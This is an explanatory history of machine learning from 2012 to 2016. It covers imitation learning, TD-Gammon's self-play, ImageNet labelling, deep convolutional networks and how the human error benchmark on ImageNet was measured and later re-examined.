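# The shift from imitating people to exceeding human performance in AI, 2012 to 2016

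## Learning from labels, demonstrations and rewards before 2012

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a programmer writes a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose model until its outputs fit a training signal, rather than writing out the rules for a task. The model is often a neural network, a large formula that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as an image into an output such as a word or a steering angle. The finished system's abilities depend a good deal on where the training signal comes from. If people supply it, the system learns to do what those people do, but a system can learn from a game's score even if no one has played the game well, or at all.

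Between 2012 and 2016, networks that learned from human labels matched the error rate measured for people on some recognition tests, and programs that learned from game scores and from playing against themselves beat the players they were compared with in some games. Both methods were decades old by then, and the early work already shows why researchers usually chose to copy people and where that approach has problems.

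### Three kinds of training signal

A *label* is the answer attached to a training example, usually by a person, such as "dog" for a photograph. Supervised learning means training a model to reproduce the labels in a set of examples. By this measure, the best possible model gives every photograph the label that the labeller would have given it. If the labeller mistakes foxes for dogs, the correct answer "fox" counts as an error.

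A *demonstration* is a record of a person doing a task, such as the view through a windscreen and the angle at which the driver held the wheel at each moment. Imitation learning trains a system to act as the demonstrator would in the same situation, so even a perfect learner would drive exactly like the driver, including any bad habits. The system learns a *policy*, a rule (here usually a neural network) that gives a probability to each possible action.

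In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a number, called the *reward*, as large as possible. A game-playing program might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no feedback on individual moves. The best possible learner then wins as often as the rules of the game allow, whether or not any person has ever played that way. But it maximises only the reward, so if the designer gives points for captured pieces instead, the best learner captures pieces and may lose the game.

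In *How common is imitation?*, Paul Christiano (2016) argued that imitation was already "a dominant training paradigm" in AI, although few researchers say they work on it. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the images, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. He allowed two exceptions, reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, which pursue an external objective. Christiano counted no systems, so this is an argument about how to describe the field rather than a measurement of it, but it is hard to dispute for his three examples. He was writing about how to keep AI systems under control, and he thought imitation was less likely to become dangerous than to stop working, at which point something else would replace or supplement it.

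### Why copying a sequence is harder than labelling

A driver's steering mistake moves the car and so changes the next view of the road, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next photograph.

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University developed ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. He trained the first version, described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988), on simulated pictures of roads. Generating 1,200 of them took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on gentle simulated curves did badly on a sharp real one. His later method, described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, trained the network on a person's driving instead. The network took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels as input and had five hidden units and 30 output units, which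 represented the steering direction. While someone drove at about four miles per hour, the training procedure adjusted the weights to match the driver's steering for the current image. After five minutes of training, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of the road that were not in the training data.

Training on the driver's images alone would not have worked. A competent driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recording contains no view from the edge of the road and no example of steering back. The network's own small errors would sooner or later take it towards the edge, where it would have no example to copy. Pomerleau therefore shifted each image in software, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and corrected the steering direction for each of the 14 new images. He could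 do this because geometry let him calculate how a driver should steer from each shifted position, but in most tasks the correct action cannot be calculated this way.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the problem can get in general. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for every step spent off the road. Suppose also that the learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate of $e$, measured in the situations that the *expert* encounters. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of the learner's policy and $J(\pi^*)$ for that of the expert. Then

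$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + eT^2.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the learner's $T$ chances to leave the expert's path. The other comes from the steps that remain after it leaves, all of which it may get wrong because its situations are now unlike its training data.

A classifier with an error rate of $e = 0.01$ makes one mistake on average when labelling 100 unrelated photographs. For a sequence of $T = 100$ actions, the bound is $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$, so every step may go wrong. This worst case can occur in a task where the expert makes one decisive turn at the start and then goes straight. A learner that would get only the turn wrong disagrees with the expert on just 1% of the expert's path, but it spends the whole run where the expert never went.

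Milder cases lie in between. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which each output builds on the one before. The paper's formula for this problem, which assumes that a slip carries over to all later outputs until a second slip cancels it, gives about 29 mistakes at these values. The same 1% error rate can therefore lead to 1, 29 or 100 mistakes, so the error rate on the expert's own data is not enough to predict the number.

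More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart round a track that floats in space, in the video game Super Tux Kart, and trained a simple controller to copy the steering. The copy did not improve as they added laps. The person's laps were all much alike, and none of them showed how to recover. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), changes who chooses the situations:

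1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again on all of it, and go back to step 2.

With enough rounds, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most about $uTe_N$ plus a constant, where $e_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations gathered over the rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. With $u = 1$ and $e_N = 0.01$, the bound in the worked example drops from 100 to 1, leaving aside the constant. If one mistake is fatal, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better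 than before.

After 15 rounds of about one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the kart track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the state of the game. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that simply copied it got stuck whenever it ended up right against one. Policies trained with DAgger learned to get free because they had been stuck during training. However, DAgger requires the expert to remain available during training and to choose actions for situations the expert would never have got into. It also does not raise the limit on performance, because the policy is still trained to match the expert's choices.

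### Backgammon, learned both ways

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained backgammon programs first by imitation and later by reward. In his first attempts, described in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, he recorded 400 games in which he played both sides, and trained networks to tell which of two possible resulting positions he had preferred. In the largest and hardest category of positions kept out of the training data, the network picked his move 65% of the time. The complete system won about 42% of 400 games against him, fairly close to his level but still below it. His program Neurogammon, which also learned from expert data, won the backgammon competition at the 1989 Computer Olympiad in London with five wins and no losses. According to *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989), no learning program had won a tournament before.

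TD-Gammon learned without a teacher through self-play, which means training a program on games against itself or its earlier versions. Its network was a *value function*, which estimates the final outcome from a given position. The program played both sides, and at each turn it scored every legal move and made the one with the best estimate.

The difficulty is that the reward arrives only when the game is over, typically after 50 or 60 moves, and does not show which of them deserve the credit. Temporal difference learning, the "TD" in the name, gets round this by treating the next estimate as a provisional answer for the present one. If the network gives White a 50% chance now and 60% one move later, training raises the earlier figure a little. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the change in the weights $w$ after step $t$ as

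$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at step $t$, $\alpha$ is a small constant that sets the size of the change, and the gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate at step $k$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the correction applies to earlier estimates. At 0 it applies only to the latest estimate, and at 1 it applies to all the earlier ones at full strength. After the last move, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$. This result is the only real information about winning used in training, and over many games it gradually affects the estimates for earlier positions, back towards the opening.

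The network started from random weights, and its first games could last thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games it was hitting opposing checkers and avoiding needless risks. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw board position was about as strong as Neurogammon. Tesauro (1992) had already reported in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that such networks surpassed comparable ones trained on a very large set of human expert examples. He then added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, which encode concepts that expert players use. This version of TD-Gammon, still trained without human moves, was far stronger than any earlier program.

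A *human baseline* is the score of particular people under particular conditions, and "superhuman" is best reserved for a system that beats a stated baseline on a stated measure. By match results, TD-Gammon was not superhuman. In 1991 it lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players. In 1992 a version with more training and a short look-ahead lost 7 points over 38 games, and a later version lost by one point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie. As Tesauro recognised, these are small samples for a game with dice, and they support little more than a claim of near-parity.

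TD-Gammon's opening moves are better evidence that it had gone beyond the experts who taught its predecessors. For some thirty years experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", a bold move that leaves a checker exposed, so a program that perfectly copied the experts of 1988 would have slotted too. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two back checkers instead. Tournament play provided evidence independent of the program's own analysis: a few leading players tried the split and did well with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared.

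### Why self-play did not spread at once

Part of the answer is that backgammon was an unusually kind game. Tesauro pointed to the dice. They push a self-playing program into varied positions, whereas in a game without chance it may circulate among a few positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself, as researchers had seen in checkers and Go. They also help to bring even random games to an end, so that the reward does arrive. And simple rules such as "exposed checkers are bad" already play better than a human beginner, which gives the network somewhere to start. He guessed that in chess and Go equally simple rules might play worse than a beginner. (AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, began by copying human games.)

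Pollack and Blair's *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* gave more reason to suspect that TD-Gammon's success was partly due to the game itself. They dropped temporal difference learning, started from a network with all its weights at zero, and had altered copies of the current champion play against it. Over 20,000 generations, the share of games the champions lost to PUBEVAL, a public program that Tesauro had trained on human preferences, fell from 100% to about 67%. This was well short of TD-Gammon's performance, but a lot of progress for such a crude method.

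The theory was not encouraging either. When Tesauro published his first results, the method had been proved to converge only for linear networks, not for the kind he was using, and he thought that training time might grow exponentially with the length of a game. Computing was also slow. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* reports that TD-Gammon's training took about 300,000 games in a month on one workstation. Still, Silver, Sutton and Muller's *Temporal Difference Search in Computer Go* cites work from 2001 on checkers and from 2009 on chess in which self-play led to master-level play, typically after weeks or months of computation.

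Outside games, programs lacked unlimited practice and a ready-made reward. A program can keep playing backgammon against itself because a computer can simulate the whole game, but a trading program, in Tesauro's example, may have only a fixed set of past prices to learn from. Christiano observed that outside very simple and well-defined domains, it was already hard to define a reward that produces the desired behaviour. For recognising what is in a photograph, the obvious reward is a point for each answer that matches a person's, which again requires people to label the photographs.

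## 2012 to 2015: labelled images bring recognition to the human error rate

People labelled the images in ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million photographs sorted under about 22,000 nouns. From 2010, researchers used part of it for an annual image recognition contest. In the first year, the winning error rate was 28.2%. In February 2015, a system trained on the contest's labels reached 4.94%, below the 5.1% that the organisers had reported for a person.

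### How ImageNet got its labels

The contest used 1,000 of the nouns as classes. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled images for training and a validation set of another 50,000 for checking their progress. Their programs then had to label 100,000 test images (150,000 in the first year), and from 2011 the organisers kept the answers secret. PASCAL VOC, the contest it was modelled on, had 20 classes and about 20,000 images. One of those classes was "dog", whereas ImageNet entrants from 2012 onwards had to tell apart 120 breeds.

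Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the labelling started with an object's name rather than a photograph. To find whippets, the researchers entered "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" into image search engines, along with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. The workers saw a set of images with a definition of the word and marked whether each image contained the object. They therefore didn't have to choose among 1,000 names or know beforehand what a whippet looks like.

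Workers make mistakes and disagree on fine distinctions, so several judged each image independently. The number of votes depended on the class. An image of a Burmese cat might need five votes, and one labelled simply "cat" far fewer. At least ten workers judged each image in an initial sample from each class, which showed how reliable a given pattern of votes was for that class. The researchers then collected votes on each remaining image until the confidence in its label passed a fixed threshold.

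An independent group rechecked images from 80 ImageNet categories and found 99.7% of the labels correct. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images and found five errors, which is the same rate.

However, these checks only establish that the named object is somewhere in the picture. Each image has one label even if it shows several things, so a photograph of a strawberry and an apple may count only as "strawberry". The organisers therefore let a program give five different guesses per image. The *top-5 error* is the share of images for which the correct label is not among them:

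$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j\le 5} d_{ij},$$

where $N$ is the number of images, and $d_{ij}$ is 0 if guess $j$ on image $i$ matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. The extra guesses make a big difference. One network from 2012 had a top-5 error of 18.2%, but its first guess was wrong 40.7% of the time.

### From pixels to a label

The winners of 2010 and 2011 built their systems in stages. Researchers designed the early stages by hand, for instance to measure the directions of edges in small patches of the image, and only the last stage learned from the labels. A *convolutional network* learns all of its stages from the labels. The one that won in 2012 is now known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto. As Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, it works like this:

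1. The input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers.
2. The first layer slides 96 filters across the image, four pixels at a time. A filter is a small grid of 11 by 11 by 3 weights. At each stop, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. This gives a map with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle.
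3. The network sets all negative values to zero. It then shrinks the map by *pooling*, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood of 3 by 3.
4. Four more convolutional layers apply their own filters to the maps from the layer before. Three ordinary layers, in which every output depends on every input, then produce a score $z_k$ for each class $k$.
5. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.
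6. During training, the loss is $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the class on the label. It is about 2.3 if the network gave the labelled class a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if it gave 0.9.
7. *Backpropagation* works backwards from the last layer to the first and calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Training then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

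A filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, so the first layer has only 34,848 weights. It would need roughly 40 billion if every output had a separate weight for every input number.

Krizhevsky and colleagues averaged the calculation in step 7 over batches of 128 images and updated each weight $w$ by

$$v \leftarrow 0.9\,v - 0.0005\,\epsilon\,w - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + v.$$

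Here $\partial L/\partial w$ is the average slope of the loss. The step $v$ keeps 90% of the previous step, which smooths out the differences between batches, and the middle term pulls the weights gently towards zero. The learning rate $\epsilon$ started at 0.01, and Krizhevsky and colleagues divided it by ten on three occasions when progress stalled. Training took about 90 passes through the images, or more than 800,000 updates.

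The procedure uses the label only at step 6 and does not distinguish correct labels from mistaken ones, although a network can average out some of the mistakes in its training labels.

### What made AlexNet work

Most of this was old by 2012. Researchers had trained networks by backpropagation in the 1980s, but networks with many layers were very hard to train, and many people concluded that starting from random weights was hopeless. In a prologue to the reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) blamed the failure on a shortage of labelled data and computing power. They also recalled that a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

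ImageNet supplied the data, and graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel, supplied the computing power. AlexNet had 60 million weights, too many to train on one of Krizhevsky's 3-gigabyte cards, so he split the filters evenly between two, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

Rectified units, which set negative values to zero (step 3), sped up learning. Earlier networks usually passed each value $x$ through a curve such as $\tanh(x)$, which flattens out for large inputs. On the flat part, a change in the weights hardly affects the output, so backpropagation adjusts the weights very little. The rectifier $\max(0, x)$ does not flatten out for positive inputs. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with rectifiers reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with $\tanh$.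 Krizhevsky and colleagues judged that they could not have experimented with such large networks without rectifiers.

A network of this size could also have memorised much of its training data. Choosing one class out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels contain about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per weight. There were two main remedies:

- *Data augmentation* makes new examples out of old ones. From each stored image of 256 by 256 pixels, the program cut random squares of 224 by 224 and flipped half of them left to right, which gives up to 2,048 versions. It also varied the colours slightly. Pomerleau's shifted road images had each needed a new steering direction, whereas a whippet moved a few pixels to the left is still a whippet.
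- *Dropout* switches off each unit in two of the last layers with a probability of one half, with a fresh random choice for every training image. A unit then can't depend on particular other units being there, and has to be useful in many combinations. In testing, all the units are on and the network halves their outputs. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

It is hard to say which ingredient mattered most. Varying the colours lowered the first-guess error by over one percentage point, and removing any of the middle convolutional layers raised it by about two. Krizhevsky and colleagues give no such figures for dropout or the random squares, and report only that the network overfitted substantially without them.

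A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced it to 16.4%. The best rival entry, which used hand-designed features, had 26.2%. The figure of 15.3% that is also quoted comes from seven networks, two of which were first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of the time. The contest's classes changed after 2010, so the most direct comparison with the first winner is on the 2010 test images, where AlexNet had an error of 17.0% and the first winner had 28.2%. The best result published on those images in between was 25.7%.

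### From 16.4% to 6.66%

These are the two lowest top-5 errors in each year of the contest, in percent, for entries that used only the training images provided:

| Year | Winner | Winner's method | Winner's error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | hand-designed features | 28.2 | 33.6 |
| 2011 | Xerox | hand-designed features | 25.8 | 31.0 |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | convolutional networks | 16.4 | 26.2 |
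| 2013 | Clarifai | convolutional networks | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | convolutional networks | 6.66 | 7.32 |

The ten-point gap of 2012 had almost closed by 2013 because nearly everyone had switched to convolutional networks. The classes and test images stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, so the fall in error from 16.4% to 6.66% is a real improvement. It is also far too large to be sampling noise, since Russakovsky and colleagues estimate a 99.9% confidence interval of 6.40% to 6.92% around GoogLeNet's 6.66%.

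Much of the progress came with depth. AlexNet had eight layers of weights, the 2014 runner-up from Oxford (known as VGG) had up to 19, and GoogLeNet had 22. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presents GoogLeNet as a way to make a network deeper and wider without using more computation. Its building block, Inception, applies filters of several sizes side by side to the same maps. Large filters need a lot of computation when there are many maps, so a layer of 1-by-1 filters first reduces the number of maps by combining their values at each position. A 5-by-5 filter over 256 maps needs 6,400 weights, but only 800 if the 1-by-1 filters have first reduced the maps to 32. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of deep learning, puts GoogLeNet's total at 7 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million.

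Some classes remained difficult. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best accuracy that any entry from 2012 to 2014 achieved on each class. It was 100% for 121 classes, such as "red fox", but as low as 59% for the hardest ones, which included "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant".

### Below 5.1%

Very deep networks were still hard to train. The Oxford group had first trained a shallower network and used its weights to start the deeper ones, and Google had attached extra classifiers to the middle layers. At Microsoft Research, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) looked for better starting weights in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* by working out how the size of a signal changes as it passes through many layers of random weights.

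Each output $y$ in layer $l$ is a sum of $n_l$ products of a weight $w$ and an input $x$. If the weights are independent and average zero, the variance of the output, which measures the size of the signal, is

$$\mathrm{Var}[y_l] = n_l\,\mathrm{Var}[w_l]\,E[x_l^2].$$

The inputs are the previous layer's outputs after the rectifier has set the negative half to zero. This halves their mean square, so $E[x_l^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}[y_{l-1}]$. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by $\tfrac{1}{2}n_l\mathrm{Var}[w_l]$, and over $L$ layers

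$$\mathrm{Var}[y_L] = \mathrm{Var}[y_1]\prod_{l=2}^{L}\tfrac{1}{2}\,n_l\,\mathrm{Var}[w_l].$$

The signal shrinks exponentially if the factors are below 1 and grows exponentially if they are above 1. Setting each factor to 1 means drawing the starting weights with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n_l}$. Nearly the same calculation applies to the learning signal that backpropagation sends backward through the network.

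With 3-by-3 filters over 512 maps, $n$ is 4,608 and the rule gives 0.021. AlexNet had used 0.01 throughout, which would halve the signal at every such layer. For one of the Oxford networks, He and colleagues calculated that starting from 0.01 would make the learning signal about 17,000 times too weak after it travelled from the tenth convolutional layer to the second. An earlier rule, which ignored the rectifier and gave $\sqrt{1/n_l}$, still worked at 22 layers. At 30 layers, training stalled completely with the earlier rule, but the network learned with the new one.

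Their other change was to the rectifier itself. Instead of setting negative values to zero, it multiplies them by a number $a$, which training adjusts along with the weights:

$$f(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } y > 0\\ a\,y & \text{if } y \le 0.\end{cases}$$

With $a = 0$ this is the ordinary rectifier. Each filter learns its own $a$, starting from 0.25, which adds a negligible number of parameters. In a 14-layer test network, the learned values averaged about 0.6 in the first layer, which keeps much of the information in the negative responses, and were generally smaller in deeper layers. The change lowered the network's top-5 error from 13.34% to 12.75%.

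Neither idea accounts for most of the record. The 30-layer network that only the new rule could train had an error of 16.59%, worse than the 14-layer one. On a large 19-layer network, the learned rectifier reduced the error from 6.51% to 6.28%, and adding three more layers made almost no difference. Adding more filters to each layer, at 2.3 times the computation, reduced it to 5.71%. This was the lowest error of any single network on the validation images, and it was still above the human figure. The 4.94% on the test images came from averaging six networks.

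Kaiming He and colleagues described this as the first published result to surpass humans on the ImageNet test, but they warned that it "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general. Their system could name a coucal or a komondor where most people would say only "bird" or "dog". It also made mistakes on images that people find easy, especially where the answer depends on context. Its top-5 error was 38% on "spotlight" and 49% on "letter opener". They wrote that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects like those in PASCAL VOC.

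Later the same month, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google reported 4.82%, again with a group of networks. Their method, *batch normalisation*, also keeps signals at a stable size, but it does so throughout training instead of only at the start. For each unit, it takes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the values $x$ over the current batch of images and replaces each value by

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta}}+\beta,$$

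where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so the network can still choose a different scale where that helps. Because the signal can no longer drift out of range, much higher learning rates become safe and training takes far fewer steps.

Adding layers could still make a network worse. In the very deep networks that He and colleagues had tried, error rose on the training images too, so overfitting was not the cause. In December 2015 the same four researchers proposed the residual network, or ResNet, in which a block of layers computes a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$ and passes on $x + F(x)$. A block with nothing useful to add can output zero and pass its input on unchanged, which is hard for an ordinary stack of layers to learn. Their deepest network had 152 layers, and a combination of several ResNets won the 2015 contest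 with an error of 3.57%. Even so, in the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote only that such networks were "quite close to human performance" on still images.

### Traffic signs and faces

Researchers had already claimed superhuman recognition on a much narrower task. In a 2011 contest to identify 43 types of German traffic sign, which are designed to be easy to tell apart, a committee of convolutional networks from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA got 99.46% of the signs right. People tested on the same images averaged 98.84%, so the networks' error rate was less than half the human rate.

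Facebook's DeepFace came close to human accuracy on faces in 2014. The test, Labeled Faces in the Wild, is to judge whether two news photographs show the same person. DeepFace learned from about four million labelled photographs of some 4,000 Facebook users, and judged 97.35% of the pairs correctly. The usual human figure for comparison is 97.53%, which people scored on photographs cropped tightly around the face. They scored 99.20% when they could also see the hair and the background.

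## How the human error rate was measured, and what later checks found

The 5.1% error rate cited as human performance on ImageNet comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who labeled 1,500 of the contest's test images.

### One annotator and 1,500 images

The human error rate is above zero even though people supplied the labels. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, explained that the workers on Mechanical Turk had only confirmed or rejected a suggested name. A person who could confirm that a dog is a kelpie may never think of the word "kelpie" when choosing among 1,000 classes.

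Karpathy built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of all 1,000 classes. The list grouped similar classes together and showed 13 example photographs for each, and the user could search it by name. As in the contest, the user could choose up to five classes per image.

He first thought of hiring workers on Mechanical Turk, then of paying undergraduates, and then organised a labelling session among the experts in his own laboratory. None of these plans worked because the task was too hard. Even after he used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 classes, people kept overlooking the right one and had error rates of 13% to 15%. He eventually practised on 500 images himself and then labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute, though some dog breeds took him several minutes each. A second expert practised on 100 images and then labelled 258.

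Russakovsky and colleagues compared both people with GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 contest, on the same images:

| | Karpathy | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Both person and GoogLeNet right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Only GoogLeNet wrong | 72 | 8 |
| Only the person wrong | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Person's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error | 6.8% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet made a third more errors than Karpathy and half as many as the second annotator. If the laboratory had published only the second annotator's result, GoogLeNet would have counted as superhuman in 2014. About half of the second annotator's errors came from not considering the correct class, which suggests that much of the gap between the two people came from differences in practice with the list of classes. Karpathy attributed the 5.1% to "our best annotators" on the web page where he let visitors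 try the test, although the score was his alone.

The two people also tended to miss different images. Both missed only five of the 204 images they both labelled (2.4%), while GoogLeNet's error rate on the same 204 was 4.9%. Russakovsky and colleagues took this as a hint that a group of people would do better than one. However, the comparison favours the people, because two annotators with five guesses each can name up to ten classes.

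Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different kinds of errors. He got 28 images wrong because they required fine distinctions between similar animals, and another 18 because he didn't realise that the right class was an option. GoogLeNet got only seven wrong because of fine distinctions. Small or thin objects accounted for about 22 of its errors and none of his, and 13 of the images it got wrong had been through a colour or contrast filter. Images with several objects, where it is unclear which one the label refers to, accounted for 24 of GoogLeNet's errors and 12 of Karpathy's. More than half of his errors therefore reflect what he knew about animals and the list of classes, rather than how well he could see.

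### Is 4.94% below 5.1%?

Karpathy labelled a random sample of the test images, and another sample would have given a somewhat different error rate. With $n = 1500$ images and an observed error rate of $\hat p = 0.051$, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.051 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.051 \times 0.949}{1500}} = 0.051 \pm 0.011,$$

or roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. The 4.94% that Microsoft's networks reached in February 2015 is well inside it. In terms of images, an error rate of 4.94% on 1,500 would be 74 mistakes, and Karpathy made 76. Google's 4.82% would be 72. The data therefore support the claim that these systems had drawn level with him on this measure, but not that they had passed him.

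His own lead over GoogLeNet was better supported. Russakovsky and colleagues treated the two error rates as if they came from separate samples, and calculated a probability of 0.022 that a lead this large would arise by chance. But both labelled the same images, so the comparison can leave out the 1,382 that both got right or both got wrong. GoogLeNet was wrong on 72 of the other 118. If each had been equally likely to make the error, GoogLeNet would have been wrong on that many or more only about 1% of the time.

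The interval accounts for the choice of images but not the choice of annotator, and the second annotator's error rate of 12.0% is far outside it. In February 2015, after the first claims to have beaten his score, Karpathy added a note to his account: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." More effort and expertise lower the error rate. He put the rate at up to 15% for his colleagues with almost no training and 5.1% for himself. Based on which of his own errors seemed avoidable, he guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit.

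Nobody had measured the error rate of a careful group of experts, so Karpathy's 3% estimate is only an informed guess. The 3.57% error rate that won the contest in December 2015 is below the whole interval around Karpathy's own score, which is good evidence that networks had passed him by then. But it is above his estimate for the expert group.

### The same networks on new photographs

Researchers had tuned their networks for years against one fixed set of images, so some of the progress might have been specific to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set, now known as ImageNetV2. They followed the original procedure for collecting and checking photographs as closely as they could, then ran existing networks on the new images.

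Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which Recht and colleagues estimated was about as much as the field had gained in five years. But the networks that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, by an even wider margin. If people had merely been fitting their methods to the old test set, the latest networks should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that repeated use of the test set was probably not the cause of the drop, and suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder.

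This left open whether the new photographs were harder for people too. If they were, the drop would be weak evidence of how networks compare with human vision.

### Trained labellers and several right answers

Some of the same researchers put that question to five people, all of whom co-wrote the resulting paper, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020). They also replaced the scoring rule, because they thought both of the usual ones were misleading. When a picture shows several objects, as with the strawberry and the apple, a single guess may name the wrong one. A program allowed five guesses can list all five turtle classes for any picture of a turtle and be marked correct without telling them apart.

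Under their rule, *multi-label accuracy*, each image has a set of valid labels, and the program or person makes one guess, which counts as correct if it is in the set. To find the valid labels, three of the labellers judged every distinct first guess that 72 networks made on 40,683 images, 182,597 guesses in all. About 18% of the images from the original validation set had more than one correct label.

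The labellers then prepared far more thoroughly than Karpathy had:

1. They trained on 3,000 images that were not in the final test, with special exercises for groups such as terriers, monkeys and stingrays that told them at once whether an answer was right.
2. They wrote a guide of some 400 pages to the differences between similar classes, and consulted a dog-show judge on difficult breeds.
3. Each person labelled 1,000 original images and 1,000 images from ImageNetV2, shuffled together, with the guide and 100 example photographs per class to hand. The median time was 26 seconds per image and about 36 hours for the whole task.
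4. All five reviewed the answers that people had given, since the earlier review had covered only the networks' guesses. They mixed in guesses from networks so that reviewers could not tell which answers were human.

These are the results in percent. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer version of the residual network of December 2015. FixRes, the best network in the comparison, was also trained on a billion Instagram images.

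| | All classes, original | All classes, new | Objects only, original | Objects only, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

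People found the new photographs hardly any harder. Every labeller's accuracy on all classes changed by less than one percentage point between the two sets, while FixRes lost almost six points and ResNet-50 more than eight. The networks had therefore learned something about the original collection that did not carry over fully to photographs gathered in nearly the same way.

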